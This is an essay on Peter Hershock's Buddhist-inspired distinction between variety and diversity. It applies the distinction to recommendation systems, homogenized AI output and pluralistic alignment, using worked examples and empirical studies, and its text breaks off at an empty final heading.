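# Peter Hershock's distinction between diversity and variety, applied to the future of AI

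## What Hershock means by variety and diversity

Peter D. Hershock is a philosopher who for many years directed the Asian Studies Development Program at the East-West Center, a research and education institute in Honolulu. He applies Buddhist ideas to present-day issues such as schooling, human rights, markets and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Much of this work rests on a distinction between variety and diversity, which most people use interchangeably. He uses "variety" to mean the number of different kinds of thing in a setting. He uses "diversity" to mean the degree to which the differences among those things are the basis for mutual contribution to sustainable, shared flourishing, so a setting can have a lot of variety and almost no diversity.

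Hershock's main book on the distinction, *Valuing Diversity* (Hershock, 2012), opens with the complaint that people still use "diversity" as a synonym for variety. By its account, the word first gained its positive sense when scientists correlated the diversity of species in an ecosystem with its vitality and resilience. The women's, anticolonial and civil rights movements, among others, began to carry the idea into wider use roughly half a century before the book appeared. Universities count the students who differ from the majority by race, religion, age or gender, ecologists count species, and both treat a higher count as better. Counting doesn't show why more is better. Holder (2013), in *Review of Peter D. Hershock, Valuing Diversity*, discussed the book for the *Journal of Value Inquiry*, and Clippard (2016), in *Buddhist Reflection on a More Equitable Future*, discussed it for the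 *Journal of Buddhist Ethics*.

Hershock (2010) had already defined both terms in an article about universities, *Higher Education, Globalization and the Critical Emergence of Diversity*. He called variety a "quantitative index of simple multiplicity" and diversity a "qualitative index" of self-sustaining patterns of mutual contribution. In his example, a university can make sure that a seminar has students from a dozen countries, which gives it variety from the first day. It cannot make sure that their backgrounds add to the class's creativity or ability to adapt, so diversity emerges later or not at all. In an essay also titled *Valuing Diversity*, Hershock (2015) later defined diversity as the degree to which differences are "activated as the basis of mutual contribution to sustainably shared flourishing" (quoted in Robbiano, 2023, *Practising Diversity in Education*). Hershock adds that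 nobody can see diversity at a glance or impose it.

A second pair of terms makes the same distinction from the point of view of the people involved. To differ *from* others is to be unlike them. To differ *for* them, as Hershock (2025) uses the phrase in *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, is to be unlike them in ways that they value. A nurse who speaks Portuguese already differs from her English-speaking colleagues, and she begins to differ for them when she helps them treat patients they used to misunderstand and they value that help.

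In the 2010 article, Hershock contrasts this idea with two more familiar attitudes. Universalists hold that people are fundamentally the same and their differences incidental, so they tend toward assimilation. Relativists hold that differences are irreducible, so they ask for tolerance. Hershock thinks both attitudes keep differences from having much effect. Tolerant neighbors, for example, can live next door to each other for thirty years without learning anything from each other.

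### Relations before things

In the first chapter of *Valuing Diversity*, Hershock draws on the Buddhist teaching of interdependence, which holds that nothing exists on its own. He uses it to reject the common-sense view that things exist first and differences among them come second. On that view, a pear differs from a hammer, but the difference has no effect on either.

Hershock reads that teaching in a strong sense. *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Great Game* (Hershock, 2020) states that relations are more basic than the things related, and that individual things are abstractions from relations already under way. This goes further than the mild reading, that things affect one another, which hardly anyone would dispute. The 2015 essay makes the same point by calling interdependence constitutive, and cites Fazang, a seventh- and eighth-century Chinese Buddhist philosopher, for whom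 interdependent things interpenetrate. Perhaps the easiest example to picture is a teacher, since a person is a teacher only in relation to students.

If relations come first, a difference is a process that goes on between two things, not just a measurable gap between finished items. Hershock therefore prefers the term "differentiation." His example is gender. A comparison of men and women at one moment would miss nearly all of what happened over about twenty-five years, as new ways of understanding gender and sexuality unsettled marriage and adoption, altered inheritance law, led to new public health protocols and changed what people mean by a family.

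A process also has a direction, and here the distinction comes in. In variation, kinds multiply and sit side by side. In diversification, new differences open new ways of interacting, and these enrich the differences in turn. (Hershock accuses global markets of converting diversity into variety, a charge that he later extends to AI.)

Hershock uses karma to explain what sets the direction in which a community's differences develop. By karma he means the pattern by which people's values, intentions and actions bring about matching outcomes and opportunities, not fate or a system of rewards. The direction therefore depends on the members' values, and members who dislike it have to change what they want as well as what they do. This also helps to explain why nobody can impose diversity, since a rule can bring people together but can't supply their intentions.

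A reader has to accept less of this than Hershock's order of presentation suggests. Someone who believes in completely independent things can still ask whether those things benefit one another, and can sort cases into variety and diversity accordingly. The strong reading adds that if relations make people who they are, then contributing to one another changes the contributors, which a simple trade would not. It also separates Hershock from European philosophers such as Emmanuel Levinas and Gilles Deleuze, who had put difference ahead of sameness without drawing on Buddhism. Hershock links the relativism often associated with postmodern thinkers to their unwillingness to rank differences, whereas he ranks them by what they lead to.

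### A zoo, a forest and a formula

His standard illustration compares a zoo with an ecosystem. A well-funded zoo might hold every plant and animal species from an ecosystem, each in its own exhibit. But the zoo's animals cannot interact, and they survive only because people keep supplying food, water, medicine and money. In the ecosystem, the species sustain the whole by interacting with one another.

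Arithmetic makes the point sharper, because ecologists seldom stop at a bare count. They often weight each species by how common it is, and one standard result is the effective number of species:

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of all individuals that belong to species $i$. If every species is equally common, $D$ equals the number of species. The more a few species dominate, the further $D$ falls below that number.

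An imaginary zoo keeps twenty species, with ten individuals of each (the numbers here are illustrative, and Hershock gives none). Each species' share is 0.05, so the sum is ln 20, or about 3.00, and $D$ is 20. An imaginary forest has the same twenty species, but one of them accounts for 62 of every 100 individuals and the other nineteen for two each. Its sum is 0.62 × 0.478 + 19 × 0.02 × 3.912, or about 1.78, and $D$ is about 5.9. The zoo scores more than three times as high as the forest, even though its species do nothing for one another.

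If somebody fenced off every species in the forest from all the others, $D$ would still be 5.9 at first, and would change only when things started to die. The formula uses only each species' share, so it leaves out pollination, shade, predation and seed dispersal. It works well for its purpose, and ecologists who care about interactions study those separately, for instance by mapping food webs. Hershock objects to treating such a number as the measure of what is good about an ecosystem or a classroom.

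Researchers who study organizations faced a related difficulty and took the opposite approach. Harrison and Klein (2007), in *What's the Difference?*, define diversity as the distribution of differences among the members of a unit on a single attribute, such as pay or opinion. They argue that the word covers three kinds of distribution, and illustrate them with three imaginary teams of eight researchers, all studying how patients experience hospital treatment. In the first team, half the members revere interpretive research and half disparage it, which is separation. In the second, the members come from eight different backgrounds, and include a linguist, an economist and a practicing physician, which is variety. Variety is greatest when members are spread evenly across the categories. (The formula above would give this team an 8, just as it gives the zoo a 20.) The third team has one celebrated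 professor and seven beginners, which is disparity.

All three are facts about composition. An outsider could establish them from personnel files and a short questionnaire before the team had met, so on Hershock's terms none of them counts as diversity. Harrison and Klein have a good reason for stopping at composition, because they want to keep a cause separate from its effects. A 2001 meta-analysis they cite found no dependable link between a team's diversity and its performance or cohesion. They attribute the mixed results in this research to researchers treating different kinds of distribution as if they were the same. Hershock's view suggests another explanation, that composition does not determine what people will do with their differences. The results are consistent with both explanations.

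The comparison exposes a drawback of Hershock's definition. In his sense of the word, "diversity is good for a group" could hardly be false, because nothing counts as diversity unless it contributes to shared flourishing. Harrison and Klein, by contrast, can test whether variety makes a team more creative, and they could find that it doesn't. Researchers can still test what turns variety into diversity, and Harrison and Klein suggest one possibility. When everyone in a group differs from everyone else, nobody can form a bloc with people like themselves, so they all have to engage with people unlike them. By that reasoning, twelve students from twelve countries are more likely to achieve diversity than six from each of two. This is a conjecture, but if it holds, an admissions office that cannot impose diversity can still make it more likely.

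### Do species compete?

In the 2010 article, Hershock writes that species can be seen as competing for scarce resources, but that it is more accurate to see each as a distinctive way of freeing up resources and putting them into circulation. Ten years later, he made a much stronger claim in a Harvard talk, *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Attention Economy*. He said that "species don't compete with each other", that competition happens within species, and that species are collaborative.

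That is wrong as biology. In the 1930s the biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of the single-celled *Paramecium* in the same culture, and one eliminated the other. When the ecologist Joseph Connell removed one species of barnacle from rocks on a Scottish shore, another species survived lower down, where the first had been smothering it.

Gause also found two *Paramecium* species that could live together because they fed at different depths in the tube. This partly supports the milder claim of 2010, but the two species only avoid competing with each other, and Hershock calls mere coexistence variety. Mutual contribution is found in other relations, such as those between flowers and bees, or between tree roots and the fungi that feed them minerals in return for sugar.

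The definition survives all this because it treats diversity as a matter of degree. A forest where some species help one another and others compete for light has some diversity, more than the zoo and less than a forest with more help in it. But the ecosystem becomes a weaker model. In the talk, Hershock calls his definition a high bar and says that natural ecosystems meet it. Lynxes may do the hare population some good by keeping it from stripping its own food supply, but they do nothing for the hare that gets eaten, so "mutual contribution" holds, if at all, between populations. Hershock would not accept a human community on those terms, since he writes in *Valuing Diversity* that nobody can live a truly dignified life until the conditions exist for everyone to do so. Differing-for also requires that somebody value the difference, and hares do not value lynxes. The forest is useful for showing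 what a count of species leaves out, but it is a poor guide to what people owe one another.

### Who judges a contribution?

Hershock calls diversity an index and speaks of its degree, which implies that one setting can have more of it than another, but he provides no scale. It might still be measurable even though he thinks it can't be seen at a glance, since demographers measure falling birth rates, which can't be seen at a glance either. One can draw some tests from his descriptions. One could remove one kind of member and see whether the rest do worse, or withdraw outside support and see whether the pattern keeps going, which it would not in the zoo. One could also ask the members what they have gained from one another, and ask again a year later. In the seminar, this might mean checking whether students from different countries still seek each other out once the professor stops assigning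 the groups. But the tests can disagree, and Hershock's definition gives no way to weigh one against another.

It is easy to slip back into counting, and Hershock does so at least once. He argues that ecological diversity is highest in ecotones, the border zones where two ecosystems meet, and infers that places where value systems collide have unusual potential for human diversity. But ecologists typically report a larger number of species in ecotones, which in his terms is variety.

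Hershock seems to let the people affected by a difference judge its value, since he requires that *they* value it. This fits his dislike of imposed standards, but it raises two difficulties. First, people sometimes value what harms them, so their approval cannot be enough. Hershock insists on this himself when his account of karma describes craving as a spiral in which getting what one wants leads to more wanting. Second, some valuable differences are unwelcome when they first appear, so approval at the time cannot be necessary either. For example, a colleague who points out that the accounts do not add up is differing for everyone in the office, but may be shunned for it. Hershock partly answers this by saying that diversity shows itself only over time and that making room for it will bring conflict, but he does not say how long to wait.

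This reflects a deeper disagreement about what flourishing is, which waiting may not settle. Hershock considers the objection that people who work together need common values, and grants that "in some degree, this is undeniable". He then warns that appeals to a common culture or a common human nature have served fascists and empires. He borrows the French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy's idea of sharing, in which each person brings something distinctive, as people do when they share a meal or a dance. The idea is attractive, but people who share an activity must at least agree on what the activity is. A group that disagrees about whether a good life is pious or free may also disagree about which of its members are contributing.

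Robbiano, who teaches philosophy at University College Utrecht, argues that a learning community has to practice diversity as one practices an instrument, with mistakes and repetition. She describes three steps. Members first learn the frameworks that shape other people's experience, so as to understand them in their own terms. They then listen to each person's story, focusing on that person rather than themselves. Finally, they enter into a dialogue in which they answer one another instead of delivering monologues in turn, and they accept that it will change them.

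She builds these steps from the writings of Dōgen, a thirteenth-century Japanese Zen master, and the American writer bell hooks. Professors whom hooks knew had done the opposite, accepting a variety of students but not letting it change anything. They welcomed cultural diversity at first, then panicked when they realized that they could not admit new groups of students and go on lecturing as before.

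Someone who has never learned another person's framework is badly placed to tell a contribution from a nuisance, so Robbiano's steps would make the members of a seminar better judges of their own case. But she interprets the two authors rather than running a classroom trial, so a dean who wanted to compare two seminars would still have no figure to use.

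## Personalized AI markets and the narrowing of choice

In *Valuing Diversity*, which predates his writing on AI, Hershock argues that global markets now profit by turning diversity into variety, and that they produce inequity in the process. He grants that markets keep widening people's choice of goods, services and ways of life, but he worries that the new differences do little for the people who live among them. To use an example that is not Hershock's, a town gains variety but loses diversity if its supermarket starts to stock forty cheeses from fifteen countries while the nearby dairies that used to lend one another milk, equipment and advice go out of business.

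To support the charge of inequity, Hershock cites United Nations figures on the gap in wealth and income between the richest and poorest fifths of the world's countries. The ratio rose from 3 to 1 in 1820 to 35 to 1 in 1950 and 86 to 1 in 1998. The gap grew while markets spread, but colonial conquest and uneven industrialization happened over the same period, so the figures can't show how much lost diversity contributed. Since then, fast growth in China and India has narrowed the income gap between countries, at least when countries are weighted by population, and both grew partly by trading more on global markets.

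### From attention to craving

The 2012 book already has a chapter on what Hershock calls the emerging attention economy. The idea goes back to the political economist Herbert Simon, who pointed out in 1971 that attention becomes scarce when information is plentiful. In the older form of this economy, which Hershock calls the Attention Economy 1.0, newspapers and broadcasters gathered large audiences, and advertisers paid to show everyone the same message about the same mass-produced goods. The internet, the smartphone and machine learning then made possible the Attention Economy 2.0, in which companies address each person separately. Their users are both customers and producers of the data that trains the companies' systems.

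Personalization works as a loop. When someone watches one video to the end and skips another, she leaves data about what she cares about. A company trains its systems on such data from millions of people to predict what will hold her attention next. She then sees more of what she already likes, and her response supplies new data. In his 2025 essay, Hershock adds that these systems can produce patterns of thought and emotion as well as predict them, so the loop partly shapes what she wants.

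The last step in Hershock's argument is the spiral of craving from his account of karma. To want something is to feel that one lacks it, so he argues that people who keep getting better at getting what they want also keep getting better at feeling a lack. *Valuing Intelligence*, his handout setting out the same argument, mentions that Netflix's algorithm earns the company a billion dollars a year by getting subscribers to pick a film within about 90 seconds, before they would leave. Recommendations now account for 80 percent of viewing on Netflix, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026).

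Hershock is less reliable on the size of this economy. In *Peter Hershock*, an interview for the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he assumes that six billion people each spend six hours a day on digital media and values their time at five dollars an hour. He arrives at about $40 trillion a day, but those numbers multiply to $180 billion a day.

The first steps of the loop fairly describe how many online businesses work. The step to endless craving is more doubtful, because it depends on what a company sells. A tailor can profit from selling a coat that fits, even though the customer may not think about coats again for ten years. A video service funded by advertising earns nothing more once a satisfied viewer stops watching, so Hershock's spiral fits it much better than it fits the tailor.

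### More choice and less freedom

Hershock says the loop leads to a "karmic cul-de-sac", which the handout describes as a relational dead end built in minute detail from the values and interests a person has expressed online. People may be perfectly happy there. In his Harvard talk, Hershock gives the example of shoppers who have their bodies scanned so they never have to buy clothes that don't fit. Likewise, they never have to hear music they dislike or meet anyone who vehemently disagrees with them about how to lead a dignified life. Hershock, who had just turned 65, says he would not have wanted the values he held at 16 fed back to him ever since.

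Of these examples, the missed argument with a neighbor about religion is more worrying than the clothes made from body scans. The argument could have changed both people. Nobody learns much from a tight collar, and body scans help people whom standard sizes fit badly. Hershock treats the two examples as parts of one trend, but his own distinction between diversity and variety separates them, because only the neighbor's difference might have contributed something.

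Hershock's explanation of how more choice can mean less freedom starts with attention. In *Consciousness, Attention, and Intelligent Technology*, an article for Buddhistdoor, he argues that freedom of intention requires freedom of attention, and that without freedom of intention "the line between choice and compulsion dissolves". Someone might choose each of forty short videos without ever deciding to spend the evening watching videos. Having ten times as many equally eye-catching videos to choose from would not give her more control over her evening.

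Hershock's test of free attention is to count ten breaths without another thought coming in. He says he has never met anyone who could do it without having practiced meditation. This suggests that people were easily distracted long before smartphones, and Hershock accepts that the attention economy exploits a weakness it did not create. He compares freedom to surfing, which by some estimates takes seven years to learn. Beginners can pick any wave they like, but they mostly get knocked about.

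### How tailored choices can become more alike

Many critics of AI worry about homogenization, a decline in the differences between what people choose, say or make. This seems an odd effect for a market that treats everybody differently because it is easy to confuse three things: the range of things one person encounters, the differences between people, and what those differences do for others.

Suppose four friends listen to podcasts. In March, they all hear news and comedy, and each also follows a different specialty (history, science, farming or law). In April, an app feeds each friend only their specialty. In May, it gives all four the same five popular genres. In June, it returns to feeding each friend only their specialty, but the four start meeting for a weekly dinner to talk about what they heard. The last column shows how many times one friend passes on something another finds useful.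 All the numbers are invented.

| Month | Genres each friend hears | Share of those genres another friend does not hear | Useful exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 3 | One third | 5 |
| April | 1 | All | 0 |
| May | 5 | None | 1 |
| June | 1 | All | 8 |

From March to April, each friend's range shrinks while the differences between them grow. From March to May, each friend's range grows while the differences shrink. Tailoring can therefore make people more alike if it leads each person to things that are new to them but popular with everyone else. April and June have the same numbers in the middle columns, but the friends' differences are useful mainly in June.

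*On The Ethical Challenge of the Predicament of AI* (Richard and Hershock, 2022) presents a conversation between Hershock and the researcher Theodoor Richard about Hershock's 2021 book, *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology*. Its introduction describes AI systems as wrapping people in "individual cocoons". These cocoons can differ greatly from one another, so Hershock's argument does not depend on people becoming more alike.

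### What happens when companies recommend things

Researchers have measured the first two quantities in real markets. Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar studied a randomized experiment at a large North American retailer, with over a million shoppers and about 82,000 products. Some shoppers saw no recommendations, and others saw suggestions from a collaborative filter, a program that recommends what similar customers viewed or bought. *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022) recounts that the filters led people to new items, but people tended to discover the same ones. The filters raised the variety of each person's purchases and lowered the variety of total sales, according to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024). This is the May pattern, and one likely reason for it is that such a filter has little data on products few people have bought,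 so it favors products that already sell.

Spotify's podcast listeners moved the other way. In the randomized trial behind *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), one group saw podcasts chosen for each listener from their music history, and the other saw podcasts popular with people of similar age and background. Personalization raised listening by about 29 percent. It lowered the diversity of the average person's listening by 11.51 percent but raised the diversity of all listening combined by 5.96 percent. As in April, each person's listening became narrower while people came to differ more from one another, which the researchers call "Balkanization".

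The two experiments may disagree less than they seem to, because they used different comparisons. People in the retailer's control group found products on their own, whereas those in Spotify's control group got a list of hits. Personalized suggestions can be more uniform than what people find for themselves and still be less uniform than a list of hits.

Evidence from Netflix fits this reading. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) built a statistical model of viewers' choices and checked it against a randomized experiment. They estimated that replacing Netflix's current system with recommendations based on popularity would reduce viewing by 12 percent and make it less diverse. Switching to an older, simpler kind of personalization would reduce viewing by 4 percent and also make it somewhat less diverse. The current system benefited titles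 of middling popularity most. Most of the team worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, which is a reason for some caution, although the company has no obvious motive to invent the finding about middling titles.

Personalization probably widens the range of what an audience watches as a whole, compared with a system that shows everybody the same hits, so it is too simple to say that it narrows choice. Hershock can accept this because he does not criticize markets for offering too little variety.

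### When the models write and shop

Recommendation systems choose among things people have made, but language models, the AI systems that write text, make new things, so similarities in their output could narrow the range of what there is to choose from. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported an experiment in which nearly 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas more creative on average, but those stories were also more alike, which left the collection as a whole with less variety.

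In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied the models on their own. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests typical of real users and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. For the 25 models they describe in detail, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The similarity between answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

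A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two really different answers to the same request would be. Jiang and colleagues report that random pairs score between 0.1 and 0.2, but only as a guide to the scale, because those pairs usually answer unrelated requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined many of the same answers and compared pairs that respond to one request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61 percent of pairs scored above 0.8 even under a setting meant to make answers more varied, so the effect remains, but it is much smaller than it first appeared.

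In one respect the re-analysis makes the models look more uniform. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. They also counted the kinds of metaphor, using the formula that gave the zoo a 20 and the forest a 5.9. The result was 6.2 for all the answers, but only 1.9 for the 617 that offered a single metaphor instead of several.

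Still, people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody knows whether 750 people would do much better. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out on a small scale by paying people online for answers, but they abandoned the comparison because they suspected that most of the answers had come from language models. If they were right, that is a sign of how far these models have already spread into what people write.

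Better instructions help somewhat. When the researchers told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea appeared in about 35 percent of the answers they could classify, down from 48 percent. But the number of different ideas did not clearly rise.

AI models have also begun to shop for people. In the Harvard talk, Hershock describes Viv, an assistant that could send his mother roses for her birthday, use his email to work out which restaurant she likes, and book a table there. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a mock online store. Given the same products to choose from, the models produced very different market shares. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) draws on this work to suggest that AI shoppers may concentrate demand on a few products, and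 that a model update may shift that demand to others.

If that holds outside a mock store, what a million people buy could depend more on which company's agent they use than on how they differ. An agent with as much information about its owner's habits as Viv was supposed to have might avoid this, but it would raise Hershock's other worry, that a person would get only what she already likes.

These studies all measure variety, in one person's choices or across many people's, so they only partly address Hershock's claim. They are relevant because people who all choose the same things have fewer differences to offer one another, but none of them shows whether one person's differences benefited anyone else. Researchers who measured only how much the four friends' listening differed would rate April above March and could not distinguish April from June. To test Hershock's claim, they would have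 to follow people who know each other and record what they pass on. They could, for example, give some groups of friends a shared feed and others separate feeds, then ask a year later what each friend had learned from the others.

### But people like what they choose

A liberal can object that adults choose these services and value what they get, so a philosopher has no standing to call the result a dead end. They could point out that Spotify's users listened to more podcasts when Spotify picked podcasts for them. One of the podcast hosts interviewing Hershock raises a similar objection, saying that if AI works out what each person wants and delivers it, "that sounds like you know we're in utopia".

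Hershock replies that freedom of choice is better than none, and that nobody wants to live under a regime that makes every decision for them, but he thinks freedom of choice is a very low standard. He retells a Buddhist story about gods who have all the food and entertainment they could want but can't become enlightened, because enlightenment takes effort and nothing in their lives requires any. He also points out that children now form their wants with the help of systems that profit from those wants. People who defend choice usually assume that a person's interests are her own, and he doubts this will be true of someone such systems have shaped since infancy.

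In the conversation with Richard, Hershock goes further and calls the individual of liberal theory a powerful fiction that is now "due for retirement", on the grounds that only relations ultimately exist. He doesn't need this claim to answer the objection. The liberal philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that a person who lets the world choose his plan of life needs no faculty except ape-like imitation. Someone who agrees with Mill can share Hershock's worry about children without giving up the liberal idea of the individual.

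Parents, schools and churches also shape people's wants before they can object, so Hershock needs to explain why shaping by an algorithm is worse. He compares algorithms to electrodes in the brain, which can make someone raise an arm and then say they did it because it itched. This overstates the influence of algorithms, because an electrode moves the arm whatever the person thinks, while a recommendation only makes some choices more likely, and people ignore most of the recommendations they see. He needs to claim only that a parent usually wants a child to outgrow her present tastes, while a company that sells her attention does not.

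His treatment of the evidence of harm is weaker. He concedes that researchers have found only a correlation between social media and depression in teenagers, and suggests that they miss the causal link because they think of consciousness as something inside one person's head. But the Spotify trial compared two randomly chosen groups and showed that personalization changed what people listened to, without relying on a theory of consciousness. Similar trials could test whether a feed makes teenagers unhappy.

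Hershock advises individuals to train their attention, through meditation or by learning an instrument, a sport or a new kind of cooking. Liberals can accept this advice, but they disagree with proposals to redesign a service whose users say they are happy with it.

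## One ethics for AI, or many that improve one another

The dispute over whether to redesign a service that its users enjoy is an example of what Hershock calls a predicament. Engineers could build the service to suit either side, but their technical knowledge doesn't determine which side they should suit. *AI as Karmic Accelerator*, a Buddhism & AI Initiative essay that draws on Hershock's work, gives the clearest account of the idea. A problem arises when people's methods no longer achieve an end they agree on, so they can say in advance what would count as a solution. Electric cars, for example, solve the problem of carbon emissions from driving. A predicament arises when people find that their ends conflict. Climate change is a predicament because people want a stable climate but also want cheap flights and jobs in coal towns. Hershock says that people can't solve a predicament but can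 resolve it, by getting clear about the conflict and committing to a different set of values and actions.

### The alignment predicament

In his 2025 essay, Hershock contrasts the "alignment problem", the technical task of making AI systems do what their designers and users want, with an "alignment predicament", in which human values conflict and AI amplifies the conflicts. If engineers solved the alignment problem completely, every AI system would do exactly what its owner wanted. A landlord's system would look for the highest rent each tenant would pay, and the tenants' systems would look for grounds to pay less. Both sides would fight harder than they could have before, even though every system was working as intended.

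In the 2022 conversation with Richard, Hershock called this amplification a greater threat to humanity than misaligned AI. He pointed out that people have committed genocide in the name of deeply held values, so an AI that embodies human values is "a profoundly frightening prospect".

In his Harvard talk, Hershock compares humanity to King Midas, whose touch turned everything to gold. He argues that people who can get whatever they wish for must take responsibility for what they value. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the same legend to explain the alignment problem, but he focuses on how badly Midas stated his wish, since Midas didn't want his dinner to turn to gold.

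Hershock also told the Harvard audience that no technological fix will be enough. That may be right, but solving problems can make a predicament less severe. Cheap solar panels made the climate less expensive to protect, even though they didn't make anyone care more about it. People also have to address the alignment problem, because a system that pursued goals nobody had chosen would not amplify anyone's values. The Buddhism & AI Initiative accepts this and asks for work on both the technical problem and the predicament.

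### Why Hershock rejects a single ethics

Hershock objects to resolving conflicts between values by picking the best ethical system and building it into every AI, because every ethical system has blind spots and machines would scale them up. A prejudiced judge harms the people who come to her court, but the same prejudice in a popular AI model could affect millions of people in a week. In AI & Faith's *Featured Interview with Peter Hershock*, he gives the example of his own Buddhist tradition, which historically treated women as subordinate to men. A technology built on the Buddhist morality of that time would have included that mistake.

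In the 2020 paper, Hershock adds that the main Western approaches to ethics, which stress virtue, duty or consequences, were not responses to technologies that change the people who use them. He has similar doubts about Chinese efforts to base humane AI on Confucian ethics. His own ideal also rules out a final code. Translators often render the Buddhist term *kuśala* as "wholesome" or "skillful", but he takes it to mean the conduct of a virtuoso, which sets a new standard for what counts as good. Even a code that captured everything people now consider good would therefore become outdated.

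These are good reasons to want an ethics that people can revise, but it is less clear that they are reasons to want more than one. A country can have a single constitution and amend it. Perhaps Hershock's best reply would be that people seldom notice their own blind spots, so they need critics who start from different assumptions. History supports this only in part. For centuries, Christian, Muslim, Buddhist and Confucian societies all tolerated slavery, so a meeting of their leading scholars might have found nothing to correct. Enslaved people could have corrected the scholars, but nobody would have invited them to represent a tradition.

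### Five traditions and a talking bear

Hershock proposes an "ethical ecosystem" instead of a single ethics, with many religious and secular traditions whose differences contribute to human and planetary flourishing. As with the forest and the zoo, it matters how the members interact. He writes that gathering input from a wide range of stakeholders does not create ethical diversity, since it may produce only ethical variety. AI ethics already has plenty of variety, with one inventory counting 167 sets of guidelines by April 2020, according to Buddhistdoor Global's *How Buddhist Principles Can Help Shape a More Ethical AI*. Another set would add to that variety even if its writers had read none of the others.

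The following example is invented and is not Hershock's. A company plans to sell a talking toy bear, run by a language model, as a companion for children aged four to nine. It asks five people for their views:

- A liberal wants parents to be able to read everything the child and the bear say to each other.
- A Confucian wants the bear to teach respect for parents.
- A Muslim wants it never to give religious rulings.
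- A Buddhist wants it to stop after twenty minutes, so that the child does not come to crave its attention.
- A Māori elder wants grandparents and aunts, as well as parents, to help choose its stories.

The company prints all five statements in a report and gives the bear a menu of five settings.

Suppose the company then asks the same five people to argue until they have one design. The Muslim points out that the Qur'an forbids spying, and asks why a child's secrets should be an exception. The liberal realizes that she protected the parents' freedom but forgot the child's, so she proposes showing parents only a list of topics, with a warning if the child is in danger. The Confucian likes the Buddhist's time limit but dislikes the abrupt ending, so they agree that the bear will finish by suggesting a question for the child to ask someone at home. The elder suggests that the question often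 be for a grandparent. The liberal then asks about children who are afraid of someone at home. The Confucian had not allowed for this, so the group adds a way for the bear to direct such a child to a teacher.

Without the Muslim participant, the other four statements in the printed report would be the same, but parents would still be reading their children's secrets because nobody would have changed that in the argument. His effect on the argument is a sign of diversity in Hershock's sense. Hershock also requires shared flourishing, however, and a lively argument can still produce a bad toy. Somebody would have to check a year later whether the children were better off, and it might have been better not to make the bear at all.

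### Pluralistic alignment

People who build language models face a similar choice. They usually align a model by asking people which answers they prefer and training it to give more answers like those. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that this aims at an average preference and treats disagreement as noise. They describe three ways a model could reflect many values instead: Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. The first is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.

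Suppose someone asks the people of a country whether a seven-year-old should have an AI companion. Sixty percent say no, 30 percent say yes with supervision, and 10 percent simply say yes.

| Kind of pluralism | How the model answers | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | It gives every reasonable answer in one reply | It can make a weak view look as strong as the others |
| Steerable | It answers from whatever outlook the user or developer specifies | It can reduce a group to a stereotype |
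| Distributional | It says no in about 60 of every 100 conversations | It gives popular answers most often, even harmful ones |

An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as significant. For distributional pluralism, one common score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

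$$D_{KL} = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of people who give answer $i$, and $q_i$ is the share of the model's replies that give it. If the model answers "no" 90 percent of the time, "yes, with supervision" 8 percent and "yes" 2 percent, the score is about 0.31. A perfect match scores 0. Sorensen and colleagues present evidence that standard alignment training can move models further from the populations they are meant to reflect. In 2025, Sorensen and others introduced a training method called Spectrum Tuning to restore some of the lost range of answers.

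A score of 0 would not count as diversity by Hershock's test because the score, like the effective number of species, describes composition and leaves out what people with different answers do for one another. Steerable pluralism resembles the bear's menu of five settings. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization as one form of steerable pluralism, so it could also build the individual cocoons that Hershock worries about. Overton pluralism comes closest to diversity, because a parent who leans toward yes will at least read the case for no. But the model may just list the views, as the company's printed report did.

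Newer methods make such lists easier to produce. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, had separate models represent different communities and another model merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to give several perspectives by itself. The communities don't learn anything from each other in either case.

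A model's answers alone may not show which values it applies. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how closely models' decision processes matched those of organizations. In one field, models that scored very differently on this match gave about equally accurate answers. A model might therefore produce the five members' final design for the bear without weighing any of their reasons.

Some researchers have moved closer to Hershock's goal. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes pluralistic alignment as helping a system represent and navigate conflicting values, without trying to eliminate disagreement. In 2024, a team at Google DeepMind tested a process more like the argument over the bear. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on divisive political questions, a language model drafted a group statement, the members criticized it, and the model revised it. People generally preferred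 the model's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups became less divided.

The members' differences changed the statement, which a survey of their opinions would not have done. But the team was looking for common ground, whereas Hershock, following Nancy, wants "shared ground", where people can contribute without holding the same view. To find diversity in his sense, the team would also need to know whether members gained anything useful from people they still disagreed with.

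### When traditions stay opposed

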